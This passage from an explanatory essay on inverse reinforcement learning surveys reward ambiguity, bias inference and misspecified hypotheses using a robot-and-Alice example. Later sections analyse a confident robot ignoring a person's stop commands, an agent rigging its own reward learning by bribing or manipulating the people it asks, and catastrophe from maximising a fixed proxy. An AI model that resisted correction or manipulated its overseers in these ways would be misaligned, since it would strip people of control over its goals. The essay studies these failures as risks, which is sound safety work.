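| The posterior jumps between opposite near-certainties | β is too high | Repeat some questions and see how often her answers change |
| Her choice looks like the worst one available | Wrong choice set | Show her the better options and ask whether she had considered them |
| Her actions miss in the same direction each time | Mistaken beliefs about the world | Ask what she expects to happen before she acts, then compare |
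| The robot becomes more certain, but she keeps rejecting what it does | Systematic bias | Give her a known goal and check whether her mistakes follow a pattern |
| A small change to the discount factor or dynamics changes the inferred behaviour | The inference is too sensitive | Repeat it with several plausible settings and keep only the conclusions that hold in all of them |

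## What human input cannot settle

The errors in the previous section come from wrong assumptions about Alice, and better ones would fix them. Other problems would remain even if the robot watched her forever.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose Alice steers a cart to a fork in her garden. Pressing "left" takes her to a bench and pressing "right" takes her to a pond. She presses left 88% of the time. With β = 1, her choices fit the hypothesis that reaching the bench is worth 2 to her. They fit equally well if pressing left is worth 2 to her and she doesn't care where she ends up.

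| Choice | Bench is worth 2 | Pressing left is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Home: left, to the bench | 2 | 2 |
| Home: right, to the pond | 0 | 0 |
| Garden with reversed controls: left, to the pond | 0 | 2 |
| Garden with reversed controls: right, to the bench | 2 | 0 |

Watching her at home can't separate these explanations, but they lead to opposite behaviour if someone reverses the controls. (The two-switch example also depended on whether the reward was for the press or for where it led.)

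As in the previous section, adding γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to a reward does not change a person's behaviour. When an action can lead to several states, the first term uses the average of Φ over them, weighted by their probabilities. In the garden, with γ = 1, setting Φ to 2 for the bench and 0 elsewhere turns the first explanation into the second. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), any two rewards that produce the same behaviour in a Boltzmann-rational person differ only by a term of this form. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity remains however rich the data is.

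The extra terms cancel only under the transition probabilities used to calculate them, so the two rewards can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an extreme example where the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. In Alice's garden that is −0.13 for left, −2.13 for right, and 0 at the bench and the pond. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly, but a robot that used it would copy her button presses wherever it went. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also points out that any behaviour in which every action has a chance of being taken has some reward that explains it, so a perfect fit isn't evidence that Alice follows the Boltzmann rule.

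*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2021 proof that watching someone in two environments with sufficiently different transition rules determines the reward up to a constant. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can also help. In the garden, this assumption would rule out a reward for pressing left.

The remaining constant makes no difference when all the options last equally long, but it can matter when the robot must decide whether to act at all. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, finds a similar limit for a class of agents whose behaviour changes exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The change in behaviour determines how rewards compare within each context, but not their absolute level. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that people's comparisons also identify only differences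 in reward, and only among the things compared. If Alice compares routes to the bench only with each other, and does the same for routes to the pond, the robot still doesn't know which place she would rather go to.

### Separating goals from biases

So far the robot has known how Alice turns her goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what the robot could learn without knowing this. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, where the planner is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases.

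Take the earlier example of short-sighted Alice, who goes to the near café every day although she would prefer the one farther away. All of these pairs predict exactly what she does:

| Her reward | Her planner | How a robot would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Near café 1, far café 2 | Looks for the highest reward within four steps | Take her to the far café |
| Always 0 | Goes to the near café whatever the reward is | No reason to do anything |
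| 1 for each action she actually takes | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Keep her doing what she does now |
| −1 for each action she actually takes | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop her from doing it |
| Near café −1, far café −2 | Looks for the lowest reward within four steps | Keep her away from both cafés |

Observed behaviour is compatible with any reward, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem that, whatever a robot does, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose the robot has to choose between two switches whose rewards lie between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no strategy guarantees less.

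The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour. A program for any pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. The three middle rows of the table take the behaviour and add a few lines of code, so they are among the simplest pairs.
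3. The last row is the first row with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple.
4. The first row contains extra information about which choices are mistakes, and how bad they are. It is therefore probably more complex than the middle rows.

For step 4, they point to experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how large this bias is for chocolate and for wine.

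Step 4 is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. The right explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If Alice's brain looks four steps ahead for coffee, the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour might do the same. The middle rows would then have to contain that program plus a few extra lines, so a preference for simplicity would favour the first row.

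This reply doesn't deal with the last row, whose length depends on the programming language. Its two minus signs can make it slightly longer, and under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves a program's probability. But in a language whose built-in search command finds the minimum instead of the maximum, the last row could be the shorter one. I think the result therefore still holds in a weaker form. Simplicity may rule out the silliest explanations, but it can't reliably distinguish a goal from its opposite.

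Adding assumptions about people does rule out the opposite goal. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the robot knows the reward for some of the tasks. They trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning, then searched for the reward that would make the network produce the observed behaviour.

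The simulated people were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Learning their biases could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But replacing an exact planner with a neural network that only approximates planning hurt performance much more than learning the biases helped, so a slightly wrong model of the person was often the better choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking at how a person reasons might help. For example, a poker player with a very strong hand decides to call. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Calling makes sense under both goals, even though they are exact opposites. Seeing whether she used the cards or his manner to estimate her chances would show which goal she has, provided that the observer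 can tell which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent his manner.

### Unlimited data about a person's choices

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano (2015) makes the problem as easy as possible by assuming unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open.

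A robot should often do better than the person it learns from. A perfect model of Alice's choices is enough to imitate her, including her trips to the wrong café. To do better, the robot needs to know which of her choices are mistakes, and it can't learn that just by predicting her more accurately. The model of her mistakes is therefore the central part of the method, and Christiano expects it to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour.

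Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter because a physicist can use either one. Two accounts of Alice's goals can also make identical predictions, but a robot that acts on the wrong one may keep her away from coffee altogether.

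Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. Most of the successful experiments in this field have been in narrow domains, with gridworlds, robot arms and simulated cars.

### When the real goal is not on the list

Bayes' rule compares candidate rewards only with each other, so it can make a robot very confident in the best candidate even when none of them is good. Suppose Alice walks to her gate either along a path or across the lawn. She prefers the lawn, but that route passes a window where a baby sleeps, so she takes the path whenever the baby is asleep, which is 80% of the time.

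Neither of the robot's two hypotheses accounts for the baby. The first is that Alice dislikes grass and will take the path 95% of the time. The second is that she doesn't mind grass and will take the path 50% of the time. The robot starts with even odds and watches 100 walks, 80 of them on the path. The odds are then 200 to 1 that she dislikes grass. After 1,000 walks in the same proportion, they are about 10²³ to 1. If Alice moves to a house without a baby, the robot will still keep off the lawn, even though she would rather cross it.

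More data of the same kind makes this worse. The posterior moves towards whichever candidate predicts her choices best, however bad its predictions are. The robot can detect the problem here by checking the fit directly. If she took the path 95% of the time, the chance of her crossing the lawn 20 or more times in 100 walks would be about one in ten million.

But this check works only if every candidate fits badly. Suppose the list also includes a mild dislike of grass, under which she would take the path 80% of the time. This candidate matches the totals perfectly, so the robot becomes confident in it and the check detects no problem. The robot would have to notice that her choices depend on whether the baby is asleep to discover its mistake. A longer list of candidates makes such failures less likely, but someone still has to think of including noise.

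### Why a confident robot stops listening

A robot that is sure of the wrong goal also has less reason to let Alice correct it. Suppose it wants to cross some unfamiliar terrain. Crossing is worth 10 if she likes the terrain and −10 if she dislikes it, and standing still is worth 0. The robot thinks that she dislikes it with probability p. It can cross without asking, or announce its plan and let her decide. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, the expected values are:

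- Crossing without asking: 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10(1 − 2p)
- Letting her decide: 10(1 − p)(1 − e) − 10pe = 10(1 − p − e)

Letting her decide is better only when the robot is more likely to be wrong than she is (p > e).

| Robot's probability that she dislikes it (p) | Her error rate (e) | Crossing without asking | Letting her decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 30% | 5% | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 9.98 | 9.99 |
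| 0.1% | 5% | 9.98 | 9.49 |

In the last row, if she tells the robot to stop, it will still be 98% sure that she has made a mistake. If its probabilities are right, it should ignore her. Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot that serves people's preferences as well as possible should not blindly obey someone irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that, by this argument, such a robot would take control away from an irrational person.

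But the robot's probabilities may be wrong. Carey argued in 2018 that an agent with a mistaken set of possible goals can end up with no reason to accept correction. If Alice dislikes the terrain, a robot that crosses it loses 10 points each time, while one that lets her decide loses 0.5 on average.

Repeating the command can help. Each independent "stop" multiplies the odds that she dislikes the terrain by 19, so after three of them the robot is 87% sure that she does. But if its list contains no goal under which she dislikes the terrain, p is 0, and no number of commands will raise it. One remedy is a stop command that works whatever the robot believes. This loses about half a point per crossing when the robot is right and saves 9.5 points when it is wrong, so it is worthwhile if the real chance of the robot being wrong, including the chance that its list is incomplete, is above 5%. The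 robot can't work out that chance from its own posterior.

### Learning the reward while pursuing it

A robot that is still learning its goal while it acts may have a reason to influence what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, and has a reason to ask the mother because being a banker earns reward more easily.

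They distinguish three kinds of learning process:

- **Riggable:** the agent's actions can change the reward it expects to learn, on average.
- **Unriggable:** the average stays the same whatever the agent does.
- **Uninfluenceable:** the reward depends only on facts outside the agent's control, so its actions can only reveal what the reward is.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose an agent's goal is to win at chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. The chance that it will want white to win is 50% whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

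Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small gridworld. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Before asking anyone, an ordinary agent values each goal at half its reward. They compared this agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. They took the mother's answer as correct.

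| What the agent knows about the parents | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Correct reward | Correct reward, counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
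| They agree, but not on what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent wastes steps on a question whose answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would leave it with a less rewarding goal. A riggable agent may even accept a loss under every goal it is considering. If asking the mother lost the child an extra point in the original example, the child would still ask her, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor.

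The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent told to pursue the goal that someone will write down in an hour has a reason to do the writing itself, but not if its goal is what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on. The 2017 version of inverse reward design is safe from this kind of influence for a simpler reason, which is that Alice writes her reward before the robot starts. But the designer then has to settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable.

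Rohin Shah argued that an agent can't rig its learning if it assumes there is one fixed, unknown reward and plans accordingly. By the rules of probability, its expected belief after any action must equal its present belief. Suppose it thinks Alice is equally likely to want cake or death (Armstrong's example), and death is easier to supply. If it bribes her to say "death", she will say so whatever she wants. A good Bayesian agent knows this, so it learns nothing from her answer and stays at 50–50.

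Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that a fixed reward can produce the same bad behaviour. An agent with the fixed reward "give her whatever she says she wants" would still benefit from bribing her. In Armstrong's harder example, a person refuses heroin when asked, but would ask for more after being forced to take it. If the agent assumes that people know what they want, a reward under which heroin is good once someone has forced it on the person would fit both facts. The agent may then conclude, without having tricked itself, that it should force heroin on the person.

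Shah answered that the original claim was narrower. An agent that plans optimally for a fixed unknown reward won't rig its learning relative to its own prior, but it can still behave badly if that prior or its rule for interpreting people is bad. Shah also agreed that it is probably unsafe to consider every possible reward while assuming that people are rational. Armstrong acknowledged having misunderstood the claim, and little disagreement remained. A fixed reward prevents one kind of manipulation, but most people would let a robot persuade them to try strawberries and not heroin, so someone still has to specify when a person's later approval counts as evidence of what they want.

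### Fixed objectives and catastrophe

Fixing the goal in advance can also be dangerous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a very capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. They ask how much information about the intended reward the proxy must contain for the result to be safe.

They compare two ways of behaving without that information. A robot with random settings will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The researchers set a safety threshold t between the values of these two results, and call anything below it catastrophic. Their theorem says that if the agent's expected value is at least t, then

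information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) · D(t ‖ b)

where D(t ‖ b) = t·log₂(t/b) + (1 − t)·log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)), and

- p is the probability that a fully informed agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this is highest
- b is the average value of optimising the best reward chosen without any information, plus half its standard deviation

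The 1/p appears because the designer writes the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. If only one outcome in a million is possible, the proxy has to rank safe outcomes highly across about a million situations.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy under the proxy, that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the intended reward reveals, and that the intended reward is independent of what is attainable. Its strongest assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. Alice's rewards don't meet this assumption, because a single weight on lava applies to every route that crosses it.

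Marklund and colleagues partly relax the last assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the values of different groups are unrelated. The bound then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group, rather than a single outcome. They argue that this will often make little difference, because similar outcomes tend to be either all attainable or all unattainable. They leave other kinds of generalisation, such as a shared weight on lava, to future work.

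The size of the bound also depends on numbers the theorem doesn't supply. With t = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p = one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is quite feasible. The researchers expect the real requirement to be far larger. In their example of a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But they also interpret D in terms of the information needed to find some safe outcome, which can be much less than a full description. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, finding one takes about 10 bits. The theorem therefore identifies conditions that would make a fixed reward dangerous, but doesn't establish that real rewards meet them.

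Where the assumptions hold, computing a posterior does not by itself avoid the result. If the robot infers a posterior once and then plans for the average reward, that average is a fixed reward. If it instead scores each outcome by its worst case under a fixed list of candidate rewards, those scores are also a fixed reward. In both cases, the information has to come from what people told the robot beforehand.

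Limiting how much the agent optimises can help. Marklund and colleagues prove that with any amount of information, however small, optimising some proxy to the right level does better than the best uninformed policy. The proof requires that equally promising uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The agent stays close to these policies and shifts only moderately towards those with a high proxy reward. This fits Bakshi and Bose's finding that a planner should search less when its reward model is less accurate, but the theorem gives no method for finding the right level.

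In November 2026, the same researchers proposed a more general measure of catastrophe in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). It compares an agent's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and with a course of events unrelated to what people want. Suppose these two outcomes are worth 100 and 0. A robot that breaks a vase might score 99, which is harmful but not catastrophic. A robot that scores 20 has undone 80% of the value that was there before, such as the benefits of past human work.

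The March paper also suggests continuing to update the reward while the agent is in use, through feedback, questions and observation. Its theorems don't cover this case, and it leaves open when updating would prevent a catastrophe. Updating also brings back the problem of influence, because the agent would be affecting the people whose answers determine its goal.
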